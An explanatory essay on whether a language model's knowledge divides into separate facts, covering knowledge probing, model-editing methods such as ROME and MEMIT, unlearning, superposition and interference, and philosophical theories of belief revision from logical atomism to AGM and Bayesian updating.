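# Does a language model's knowledge divide into separate facts, and what depends on the answer

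## What it means for a model's knowledge to consist of separate facts

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and in the process it picks up a great deal of information about the world. For example, almost any such model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Researchers usually say that the model knows this fact, and much of their work treats each fact as separate, so that someone could change, delete or check it without affecting anything else the model knows.

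It is not obvious what changing, deleting or checking a single fact would involve. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should change the model's answer under every wording of the question and make its directions to the tower lead to Italy, while leaving the Louvre in Paris. Deleting the tower's location is harder to define. The model would have to lose the answer to the direct question, and presumably also the ability to work it out from the tower's distance to Notre-Dame. Checking whether a model knows a fact is difficult too, because it may answer one phrasing of the question correctly and another incorrectly, and there is no rule for how to record that result.

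### The database picture

The usual notation for a single fact is the triple, which comes from databases and consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, holds facts in roughly this form. A large collection of triples is a knowledge base, or a knowledge graph if one pictures the subjects and objects as points and the relations as lines between them. A user queries it by leaving a place empty, as in (Eiffel Tower, located in, ?). If an editor corrects a triple, every query that looks it up returns the new answer, and the other triples stay the same.

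Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues applied this view to language models in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took facts from Wikidata and three other sources, turned each into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. The best model was the large version of BERT, a 2018 model that learns by guessing hidden words. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it placed the right word among its top ten guesses 57.1% of the time, with no training for the task. A knowledge base they built with a purpose-made extraction system reached 63.5%. Many later studies adopted the same test.

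Even in early tests, language models behaved only roughly like lookup tables. Petroni and colleagues found very poor performance on some relations, especially those where a subject can have several correct objects and an object several subjects. Scores also varied with the sentence used to query the model, which they took to mean that the test gives a lower bound on what a model knows. A 2021 review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, reported that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when experimenters added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and that some of its correct answers came from superficial cues in the wording.

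This definition is still in use. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines knowledge as a set of specific pieces, and counts a model as having mastered a piece if it can fill in the missing word. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge is most commonly defined as the ability to answer the corresponding question. But the unit is now defined more loosely. In *AFCS* (2026), a work on generating training text, an atomic fact is a minimal assertion that a reader can verify against a passage of the source, and it can be about a table row or a date instead of a named thing. It is most useful to define an atomic fact broadly, as any single statement that people treat as able to be true, known, changed or deleted on its own.

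Newer and much larger models still do not behave as if each fact were stored in a single record. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. If all the formats drew on one record, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should retrieve it in any other format it could already handle. The model failed to do so in 47.9% of the testable cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model failed in 50.3%.

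A model counted as already able to handle a format if it answered reliably on only a quarter of the facts, so some of these failures may reflect a weak ability to handle the format. That probably does not explain all of them. Elhelo and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the 7-billion-parameter model that allowed for some facts and some formats being harder than others. They found that particular combinations of fact and format still mattered, and increasingly so as training went on.

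### Four claims

The database picture bundles together four claims that need separate evidence:

- The content claim: one can write out what a model knows as a list of separate statements.
- The storage claim: each fact sits in its own small part of the model.
- The independence claim: one can change or remove a fact while all facts that do not follow from it stay as they were.
- The scoring claim: one can measure a text's accuracy by judging its separate statements one by one.

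A database satisfies the first three claims together, which makes them easy to confuse when discussing models, but one can be true when another is false. Consider a compressed file that contains a long list of landmarks and their cities. The list is definite and anyone can recover the Eiffel Tower's line from it, but there may be no stretch of the file that holds only that line. In that case the content claim is true and the storage claim is false. Independence could still hold, because with enough computation someone could find a set of small changes across the file that together change the tower's city to Rome and leave every other line the same.

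Conversely, changing one fact can damage another even when the two are stored separately. Suppose a model stores the tower's city in one small group of weights and its height in another, so that the storage claim is true of both, but the part that retrieves the height takes the output of the first group as an input. Rewriting the city then garbles the height, although neither fact follows from the other.

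The content claim is difficult to apply because one must decide what goes on the list of facts. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a reworded version with Hamburg. They also ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. If it cannot, each entry on the list depends on others. Similarly, a model might name Paris when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but reject the statement that the tower is in France. One could list a model's answers to particular questions, but to list the facts it knows, one would have to decide how to treat such cases.

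Scoring evaluates only the text. A checker can mark "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" true whether a model or a person wrote it, so the result reveals nothing about the inside of the model. A model with a flawless internal database could also write, "The Eiffel Tower went up in Paris in 1889. The city planned to take it down after twenty years." Both sentences are true, but a reader could conclude that the tower is gone.

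### Who relies on which claim

Model editing aims to change a chosen fact in a trained model without training it again. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes this in practice as replacing the model's output for a particular prompt, usually by adjusting the weights. The fact to be changed is normally written as a triple, so editing starts from the content claim. Editing is also meant to leave other facts unchanged, which assumes the independence claim. Only the methods that first look for where a fact is stored and then rewrite that place depend on the storage claim.

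Unlearning is the attempt to remove some knowledge from a trained model, such as private information about a person, and keep the rest. It relies on the content claim because someone has to specify what to remove, and on the independence claim because the removal must leave the rest intact.

Factuality scoring splits a text into short statements and checks each against a source. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses a language model to do the splitting, telling it to break each sentence into "independent facts". The corresponding instructions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) require every unit to be a single, indivisible fact, but forbid splitting a complex sentence if that would damage its meaning, which implies that some sentences can't be divided cleanly. These methods assume that the facts in a text can be checked separately, but they don't require the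 model to store them separately.

Interpretability research tries to explain the computation inside a model. It relies on the content claim and, when it tries to locate a fact, also on the storage claim. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the property they need decomposability. A model is decomposable if one can describe its internal state in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features. A feature is a component of the internal state that stands for something, such as "this text is in French". Without decomposability, a person would have to keep the whole model in mind to understand any part of it.

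### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training sets the model's weights, also called parameters, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each text. A lasting edit therefore has to change the weights, because a change to the activations lasts only while the model processes that text.

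For every token the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers that begins as a code for the token and its position. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), processes each token's vector by itself. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as a sum:

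vector after the layer = vector before it + attention's contribution + the MLP's contribution

Each layer adds its output to each token's vector, and later layers read from this running total. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An MLP consists of two tables of weights with a simple filter between them. The first table compares the incoming vector with many patterns and produces one number for each, carried by a unit called a neuron. The second table turns these numbers into the vector that the MLP adds. In one of the plainest versions of the storage claim, Meng and colleagues treat this as a lookup, in which the key is a pattern for the subject and the value is information about it. They hypothesize that when the model processes the last token of "Eiffel Tower", MLPs in the middle layers add what it has learned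 about the tower, and attention in later layers then carries that information to the end of the prompt, where the model outputs "Paris".

Elhelo and colleagues searched the same parts more finely, looking for a small set of neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) that the answer depends on for one fact in one question format. In one test, on countries' official languages in a 7-billion-parameter model, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. So small separable parts seem to exist, but a single fact has several of them, one for each question format. The search penalised any set that disturbed other answers, so it favoured separable sets over shared ones. The researchers warn that an edit or deletion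 aimed at one format could leave the fact intact in the others.

### Directions and superposition

A running vector of three numbers would mark a point in ordinary space, and a direction would be an arrow from the origin. A model can represent an item by assigning it an arrow, with the vector extending further along that arrow when the item is more strongly present. Three items fit because three arrows can stand at right angles to one another, so moving the vector along one doesn't change how far it extends along the other two.

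At most three arrows can be mutually perpendicular in three dimensions, so if a network represents six items there, some of their arrows must overlap. A network is in superposition when it represents more items than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that a single procedure can read every item back to a stated accuracy.

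The most even arrangement puts the six arrows along the lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty faces. Every pair overlaps by 0.447, on a scale from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same line. Shi and colleagues quote a classical bound showing that no arrangement of the six arrows has a smaller worst overlap. Moving the vector one unit along any arrow shifts the readings of the other five by 0.447, up or down. When changing one item disturbs another in this way, the effect is called interference.

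Training can arrive at a different layout. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent six features in three dimensions. The features came in two groups of three, and the members of a group always appeared together. The network tended to settle into three pairs of opposite arrows pointing to the corners of an octahedron, with each pair joining features from different groups. Each arrow is perpendicular to four of the others and opposite the fifth. Opposite features can share a line because the network counts negative readings as zero, so when only the "up" feature is present, the negative reading for "down" is dropped. If both are present in equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. The layout works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

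Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so the overlaps can be far smaller than 0.447. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks. If facts lie in superposition, the content claim could still hold, because each item remains readable. The independence claim would be more doubtful, since an edit along one direction also changes whatever overlaps with it, unless the editor compensates.

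A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weaker evidence of superposition than it may appear. Shi and colleagues describe two features represented by perpendicular directions, each aligned with one of two neurons. If both directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are as separate as before.

### Entailed changes and side effects

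When an edit changes a model's knowledge so that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, some of the model's other answers should change too. They should now place the tower in Italy and direct a visitor from Berlin south. These entailed changes follow logically from the edit, and a model that fails to make them has not learned the new fact. If the edit also moves the Louvre to Rome, that is a side effect, a change to a fact that should have stayed the same. The independence claim rules out side effects and permits entailed changes. Meng and colleagues test for both on the web page that accompanies their paper. After the edit, a model should not place every other tourist attraction in Rome, but its answers should reflect that seeing the tower means a trip there.

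The literature uses "ripple effects" for both. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term for the changes that an edit entails. If Messi changes teams, for example, his league may change, and perhaps his country of residence. They fault editing methods for failing to make such changes. Their benchmark also includes facts that an edit should leave alone. Adding a brother to the musician Prince, for example, should not change who his mother and existing sister are.

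Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use "ripple effect" to mean damage to other facts. They find this damage concentrated among facts whose internal representations resemble that of the edited fact. They write that editing methods aim to eliminate the ripple effect completely. A method that left every other answer in the model unchanged would meet that goal, but it would fail Cohen and colleagues' test on every fact that the edit entails.

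## What else must change when one belief changes

To tell an entailed change from a side effect, we have to know which facts follow from an edit. Sometimes this is easy. If an edit places a tower in Rome, the tower must also be in Italy. But about a century of philosophical work on how beliefs depend on one another suggests that a new fact often doesn't determine which other beliefs should change.

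### Logical atomism

Logical atomism, which Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein developed in the early twentieth century, was an ambitious attempt to divide knowledge into separate facts. For Russell, an atomic fact consists of one thing with a simple quality or several things in a simple relation, which is close to a triple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism*, he held at times that anyone who had a list of all the true atomic statements and knew it was complete could in theory deduce every other truth.

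In his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein added that elementary propositions are independent, meaning that each can be true or false whatever the truth of the others. Russell probably did not agree. In 1914 he wrote that he did not believe one atomic fact could be inferred from another, but he left open the possibility that it could. In 1936 he mocked the claim that atomic facts are independent.

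Colours are a problem for this view. "This point is red" and "this point is blue" both look elementary, but they cannot both be true of the same point at the same moment. Wittgenstein first expected further analysis to reveal a logical contradiction between them. *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (Proops, 2004) describes how he gave up this hope in 1929 after considering qualities that come in degrees. Suppose "A has two degrees of brightness" means that A has one degree, x, and another degree, y. Then if A had only one degree, it would make sense to ask whether it was x or y, but that question is absurd. Wittgenstein concluded that some elementary propositions exclude one another.

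Triples have the same problem. The triples (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) and (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) exclude each other, but their form doesn't show this, so a database needs a separate rule that a building has only one location. A weaker principle, that facts about different things are independent, avoids this problem. Editing tests rely on a similar assumption when they require the Louvre to stay in Paris after an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

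The atomists never produced a list of elementary facts either. Wittgenstein later said he had not thought it was his job, as a logician, to decide which things were simple. Russell came to think that analysis needs only relative simplicity, so we can treat a class of statements as atomic even if someone later divides them further. The atomic facts in research on language models are atomic only in this relative sense, so any list of what a model knows depends on a choice of unit.

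### The web of belief

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine argued that experience can confirm or refute statements about the world only as a group. Suppose a visitor to Paris goes to what she thinks is the Champ de Mars and sees no tower. She could conclude that the Eiffel Tower is somewhere else, that she has come to the wrong park, that fog is hiding the tower, or that she is hallucinating. At least one of her beliefs is wrong, but the observation doesn't show which. Quine held that people can keep believing any statement by changing enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic.

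Quine and Ullian later called this structure a web of belief. As Hase and colleagues summarise it, core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones, but any belief can be overturned.

This is mainly an argument against the independence claim. One could still list every statement in the web, but what else should change with any of them would depend on the rest of the web and on what the person would rather keep. Quine also thought it misleading to speak of the empirical content of a single statement. If he was right, the content claim is doubtful too, because no statement on the list would have definite content apart from the others.

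### The AGM theory

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a mathematical theory of how a rational person changes their beliefs. Work on belief revision still centres on this theory, called AGM after their initials, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that already includes everything that follows logically from them. There are three ways to change K:

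- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the remainder no longer implies it.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

One can build a revision from the other two operations by first giving up the negation of p and then adding p:

K \* p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

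A rational revision by a new belief p must include p, and it must be consistent unless p contradicts itself. It may contain only what follows from the old beliefs together with p. If p is consistent with the old beliefs, all of them must stay. Logically equivalent inputs must produce the same result. Contraction, which removes p, must also lose as little as possible, so that adding p back restores everything that was removed with it. This last condition is controversial.

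*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) relates model editing and unlearning to these operations. Editing most resembles revision, and unlearning most resembles contraction, which removes a belief without asserting its opposite. By the AGM standard, a model that has unlearned the Eiffel Tower's location must not keep any set of facts that implies it, such as the tower's exact distances from several other landmarks.

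But AGM does not determine which of those facts to remove. A person who believes that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France must give up at least one of these beliefs to stop believing that the tower is in France. A "selection function" picks the best of the parts of K that are as large as they can be without implying the unwanted sentence, and the new belief set contains whatever the chosen parts have in common. Any selection function satisfies the basic conditions, including one that keeps the belief that the tower is in Paris and drops the belief that Paris is in France.

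Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that people would give up a single fact before a law of nature. With such a ranking, the theory gives a definite answer about which beliefs to give up, but someone has to supply the ranking.

A complete list of someone's beliefs would not determine which others must change when one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. The same conclusions follow from both sets of beliefs. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob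 now expects her not to. Two language models could likewise give the same answers to every question before an edit and reasonably give different ones afterwards.

AGM also fails to guarantee that unrelated beliefs survive. A person who learned that the tower was in Rome could keep only this belief and its logical consequences, and still satisfy the conditions for revision. Rohit Parikh and others have added rules to prevent this. The rules divide a belief set into parts that share no elementary statements, and allow changes only in the parts the new information concerns. Every belief set has a unique finest division of this kind, which is about as close as the theory comes to the independence claim. However, Abe and Bob have the same belief set, and it divides into one part about the party and another about Smith. Under Parikh's rule, Bob would have to go on expecting Smith's vote even though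 he has lost his only reason for expecting it.

### Degrees of belief

AGM treats belief as all or nothing. Bayesian theories instead give each statement a probability, and when someone learns s, the probability of any other statement x becomes:

new P(x) = P(s and x) / P(s)

Suppose biologists discover a species, and a reader thinks there is a 40% chance it is a vertebrate and a 2% chance it is a venomous vertebrate. On learning that it is a vertebrate, the reader should think there is a 2/40, or 5%, chance it is venomous. A second reader who also started with 40% for a vertebrate, but with 10% for a venomous vertebrate, should now think the chance is 25%. The rule gives each reader an exact answer, but the answer depends on the reader's starting probabilities.

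The rule breaks down if s had a probability of zero, and it gives fragile results if the probability was tiny. This matters for editing because, as Hase and colleagues note, almost all evaluations change a true answer to a false one. A well-informed reader might allow one chance in a hundred thousand that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the reader then learns that it is there, what they should conclude depends on how they had split that tiny probability between explanations such as a recent move and a lifelong mistake about where Gustave Eiffel built it, and few people have a settled view on that.

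### What an edit leaves unspecified

Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing, several of which come directly from these older debates. They take Bayesian reasoning as their standard, so the dependence on starting beliefs is a problem for them too. They illustrate it with Carl Hempel's 1945 puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple fits the second statement, so it should also count as evidence for the first, although it seems odd to learn about ravens by looking at apples.

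The puzzle goes away once we consider how many objects remain unseen. Suppose every raven so far has been black and only one object in the world is left to inspect. If it turns out to be a green apple, all ravens are certainly black. If millions of objects remain, the apple provides almost no evidence. Two people who disagree about how many objects are left can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

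The same applies to an edited model. If it gives a surprising answer to a related question, the edit may have failed, or the model may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from unusual background beliefs. To tell which, a tester would have to find out what the model believed before the edit. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had done so.

The problem of many possible worlds arises even when everyone shares the same background beliefs. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian or both from some third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the world as we know it, but it is often unclear which one that is. A tester would therefore have no correct value against which to check the edited model's probability that Obama is American. Simple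 edits raise the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

The compatriots example is also a problem for the definition of independence. If each man has only one nationality, the edit requires at least one nationality to change, but it implies neither that Obama is not American nor that Trudeau is not Canadian. If every fact that the edit leaves undecided had to stay as it was, both men would keep their nationalities and the edit would be false. Whichever nationality changes, the change is neither clearly entailed by the edit nor clearly a side effect.

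Missing context makes edits still harder to interpret. A typical editing method receives only a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and a new answer, "London". A person who heard this could ask for the source and the evidence. Even if the source were trusted, the claim could mean that the Space Needle has moved or that the old belief was always wrong. If it has moved, its history in Seattle stays true, but if the old belief was wrong, much of that history would have to be removed. Belief revision theorists call the first kind of change updating and the second revision, and a prompt with a new answer doesn't indicate which one the editor wants.

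The source also matters because developers may want a model to accept their corrections but resist a user who insists on a falsehood or someone who retrains it to remove its safeguards. Hase and colleagues point out that editing evaluations don't distinguish these situations. AGM doesn't distinguish them either, since it requires a person to accept every new sentence they receive. Later theories allow a person to reject inputs that aren't credible.

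### Whether a model has beliefs to edit

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs. According to Hase and colleagues, Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained on the writing of many people is better understood as a simulator of them. On this view, beliefs belong only to the person the model is imitating in a given context. An edit might then change what the model writes when it imitates an encyclopedia but not when it imitates a travel blogger. That would look like a failure to generalise, even though nobody's beliefs would be inconsistent.

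However, developers train chatbots further with human ratings, which reward true and consistent answers to some extent. Hofweber and colleagues argued in 2024 that this training is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues think it could be enough, but say nobody knows how far such training has this effect.

More recent accounts attribute the beliefs to a character. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that a model first learns a range of personas from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which has its own goals, beliefs and values. On this view, an edit would need to change what the Assistant believes, whether or not it changed the other personas. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the stronger view that simulated characters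 can really have minds, which emerge as a user and a model try to predict each other. If so, a character's beliefs depend partly on the conversation, and someone who can edit only the weights has limited control over them.

Even a model with stable beliefs of its own might not revise them well when someone edits it. Editing usually means training the model briefly on the new answer. Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect this to make the model revise its beliefs rationally, because learning from fixed data never requires it to practise revising them. They also mention contrary evidence from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved more informative.

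It is also unclear where to look for a model's degree of confidence. A model could express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it a probability of 80%, or by always writing the answer followed by "I am 80% sure". An edit that raises the answer's probability to 95% may not change the confidence the model states.

### How much independence survives

Many facts have few consequences, and Quine allowed for this. He thought that some experiences would lead people to revise only a belief about whether Elm Street has any brick houses, for example, and a few closely connected beliefs. Belief revision theorists also expect unrelated beliefs to be separable. Under one variant of AGM contraction, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this highly implausible, because a scholar should be able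 to stop believing that her car is outside without doubting that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, and vice versa. These examples make a good case that beliefs on distant topics are independent. They make a weaker case for facts on the same topic, where editors most need to know what should change.

Another reply is to test edits in an artificial world where the right consequences are known. Hase and colleagues did this with a small set of made-up facts and a Bayesian model that computes the correct probabilities after each edit. The consequences are unambiguous only because the experimenters chose which facts depend on which and how much weight each edit carries, so the method doesn't settle real cases, such as where the prime minister would live.

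In practice, an editor may not need a general theory. Someone who corrects a company's address in a model could list the questions whose answers should change and those whose answers should stay the same, then test both. This is probably the best reply for everyday corrections. It replaces the independence claim with a more modest one, that an edit can succeed relative to a stated list. But it leaves questions outside the list untested, which is a serious limit for unlearning, because someone trying to recover deleted information can ask about anything.

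These arguments concern which beliefs ought to change together. They can't establish how a network stores what it knows, because the weights need not follow the same pattern. A model could store the tower's city and its country separately, so an edit that changed the city to Rome might leave the country as France. It could also store the tower's height and who wrote *The Tempest* in overlapping weights, so that an edit to one damaged the other, although there is no rational reason to change them together.

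## How facts stored in the same weights interfere

Researchers measure how much facts in shared weights interfere by treating one weight matrix as a store of facts and calculating how much overwriting one fact changes the others.

### Keys and values

The store is the second of the two tables in an MLP. If k is the list of neuron activities that enters it (the key), W the table and v the vector that the MLP adds to the running total (the value), then:

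W k = v

The model computes each number in v by multiplying one row of W by k, entry by entry, and adding the products. Meng and colleagues read the key k at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower".

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) looked for such key-value pairs in a small transformer trained on artificial facts. Prompts with the same answer had similar keys and values, while an unrelated fact had a clearly distinct pair. This result fits the account, but it comes from inspecting a few plots.

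GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of "The Eiffel Tower" is the same whether the sentence then mentions the tower's city or its height. An entry in this store is therefore often closer to a record about a subject than to a triple, and the value stored for the tower has to serve every question about it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, which makes sense because the two sentences have different subjects and so different keys.

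### Overwriting one entry

To change a fact, an editor needs a new table W' that turns the same key into a new value. Meng and colleagues search for that value before they change the weights. They look for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer when the vector replaces the MLP's output at the end of the subject. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

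Let d be the new value minus the old one. The simplest edit adds a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of d times the j-th number of k, divided by k·k. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For any other key b, the output then shifts by:

(k·b) / (k·k) × d

If b is the edited key, the fraction is 1 and the edit succeeds. For any other fact (a bystander), the fraction is the share of the edit that leaks into it.

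Suppose each key and each value has only two numbers, and the numbers in a value are scores for Paris and Rome. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an editor changes the tower's value from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so the change d is (−10, 10).

| Landmark | Key | Overlap with edited key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
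| Louvre | (0, 1) | 0 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Notre-Dame | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (14, 0) | (8, 6) |

The Louvre's key is at right angles to the tower's, so the edit doesn't change the Louvre's value. Notre-Dame receives 60% of the edit. Its score for Paris is still higher than its score for Rome, so a test of the model's top answer would miss the damage. A second edit with the same overlap and the same d would bring Notre-Dame's value to (2, 12), and the model would then place it in Rome.

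### The ROME and MEMIT rules

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), reduces this leakage by taking into account which keys the store already holds:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C is a table that records, for each pair of neurons, the product of their activities, added up over all the stored keys. Its inverse, C⁻¹, undoes multiplication by C. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of k along directions many keys use and enlarges the parts along rarer directions. The ᵀ turns the result into a row. Λ is a column equal to d divided by (C⁻¹k)·k, which ensures that the edited key gets exactly the new value. Multiplying the column by the row gives a table the same size as W.

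C⁻¹k is the right row because it keeps the shifts in the bystanders small. If a row r is scaled so that r·k is 1, each bystander b shifts by d times r·b. Among rows scaled this way, the multiple of C⁻¹k minimises the sum of the squared shifts over all stored keys.

Suppose a store holds only the keys (2, 1) and (2, −1). Under the simple rule, (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 60%, of an edit to one key would leak to the other. For these keys, C multiplies the first entry of a list by 8 and the second by 2, so C⁻¹ turns (2, 1) into (0.25, 0.5). The product with (2, −1) is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so nothing leaks. The same correction removes all leakage whenever no stored key is a combination of the others. In two dimensions, at most two keys can meet that condition, so adding a third makes at least some edits leak.

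MEMIT extends the method to many edits at once, spread over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its change to each table as:

R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, Kₚ those of earlier edits, and K₀ those of a sample of old facts, usually 100,000 Wikipedia triples. R contains the required changes in value. The bracketed term has the same role as C. MEMIT finds the best compromise between the new facts and the old, whereas ROME requires the exact new values.

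### Interference after many edits

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens when someone applies the ROME rule again and again. After n edits, a bystander's value has shifted by:

p(k₁, b) d₁ + p(k₂, b) d₂ + … + p(kₙ, b) dₙ

Here p(k, b) is the overlap between an edited key and the bystander's key:

p(k, b) = (C⁻¹k)·b / (C⁻¹k)·k

This is the earlier fraction after whitening, which means rescaling the keys so that they spread equally in all directions. If every p is zero, the bystander doesn't change. Facts edited early are bystanders to all later edits, so interference affects them most.

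The formula is exact for a single table if the bystander's key stays the same. An edit in an earlier layer can change that key. Later layers determine whether a shifted value changes the model's answer.

Two questions about the same subject can have an overlap of 1. In that case, whitening can't separate them, and the edit preserves the tower's height only if the new value still contains that height.

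### Overlaps in real models

Hu and colleagues measured overlaps among 128 facts in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They found non-zero overlaps in every layer of every model. Most were close to zero, a few were very large, and the average was about zero.

Overlaps seem to be smaller in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest overlap was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small and 0.35 in GPT-2 Large. The main evidence across model families is weaker. Hu and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the overlaps, which measures how sharply their distribution peaks and how heavy its tails are, tended to rise with model size. But doubling every overlap would leave kurtosis unchanged, so it doesn't measure how large the overlaps are.

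The largest overlaps that Hu and colleagues found probably come from subjects sharing a last token. In GPT-J's first layer, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, as did Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model treats closely related facts alike, but all seven pairs at 1.00 have subjects with the same ending, such as "Trabaud" and "Rambaud". The key comes from the subject's last token, and GPT-J runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives nothing from earlier tokens. Two subjects with the same last token therefore have identical keys in that layer, which would explain overlaps of 1.00. Editors usually work on later layers, where this matters less.

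These cases also suggest that some overlaps may not be superposition. Two keys may overlap because the network has more facts than dimensions, or because the facts have something in common. Both kinds of overlap cause the same leakage, but a wider network would reduce only the kind caused by having too few dimensions.

There is some evidence that similar facts are harder to edit together. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, used MEMIT to edit batches of 100 facts in Llama 3 8B. MEMIT succeeded on 86% of a varied batch, but on only 71% of a batch of French sentences about capital cities, 64% of a similar Chinese batch and 56% of a mixture of the two. Similarity may not explain the whole gap, because the varied facts came from an existing dataset and a language model generated the others. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* found no such effect. MEMIT did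 about as well on a batch that mixed two relations as it did on average when each relation was edited separately.

### Does interference grow in proportion to the number of edits?

Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and found that the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. They say that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they fitted no growth law to the results.

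Their own measurements suggest slower growth. If the overlaps average zero, some edits push an unedited fact one way and others push it back. Suppose two edits shift a number by x and y, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The square of the total is x² + y² + 2xy, and the last term averages zero. After n such edits, the average squared total is proportional to n, so the typical total grows with the square root of n. If each edit shifts the number by 0.01, then 10,000 edits in the same direction shift it by 100, but 10,000 with random signs typically shift it by about 1.

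This cancellation isn't guaranteed. An average of zero over all pairs of facts doesn't imply an average of zero for each bystander. The Louvre might overlap positively with most other museums, and if a run of edits moved those museums to Rome, the effects on the Louvre would add up. A single very large overlap can do more damage than thousands of small ones. Each d also depends on how earlier edits have changed the table, so damage from those edits may make later corrections larger.

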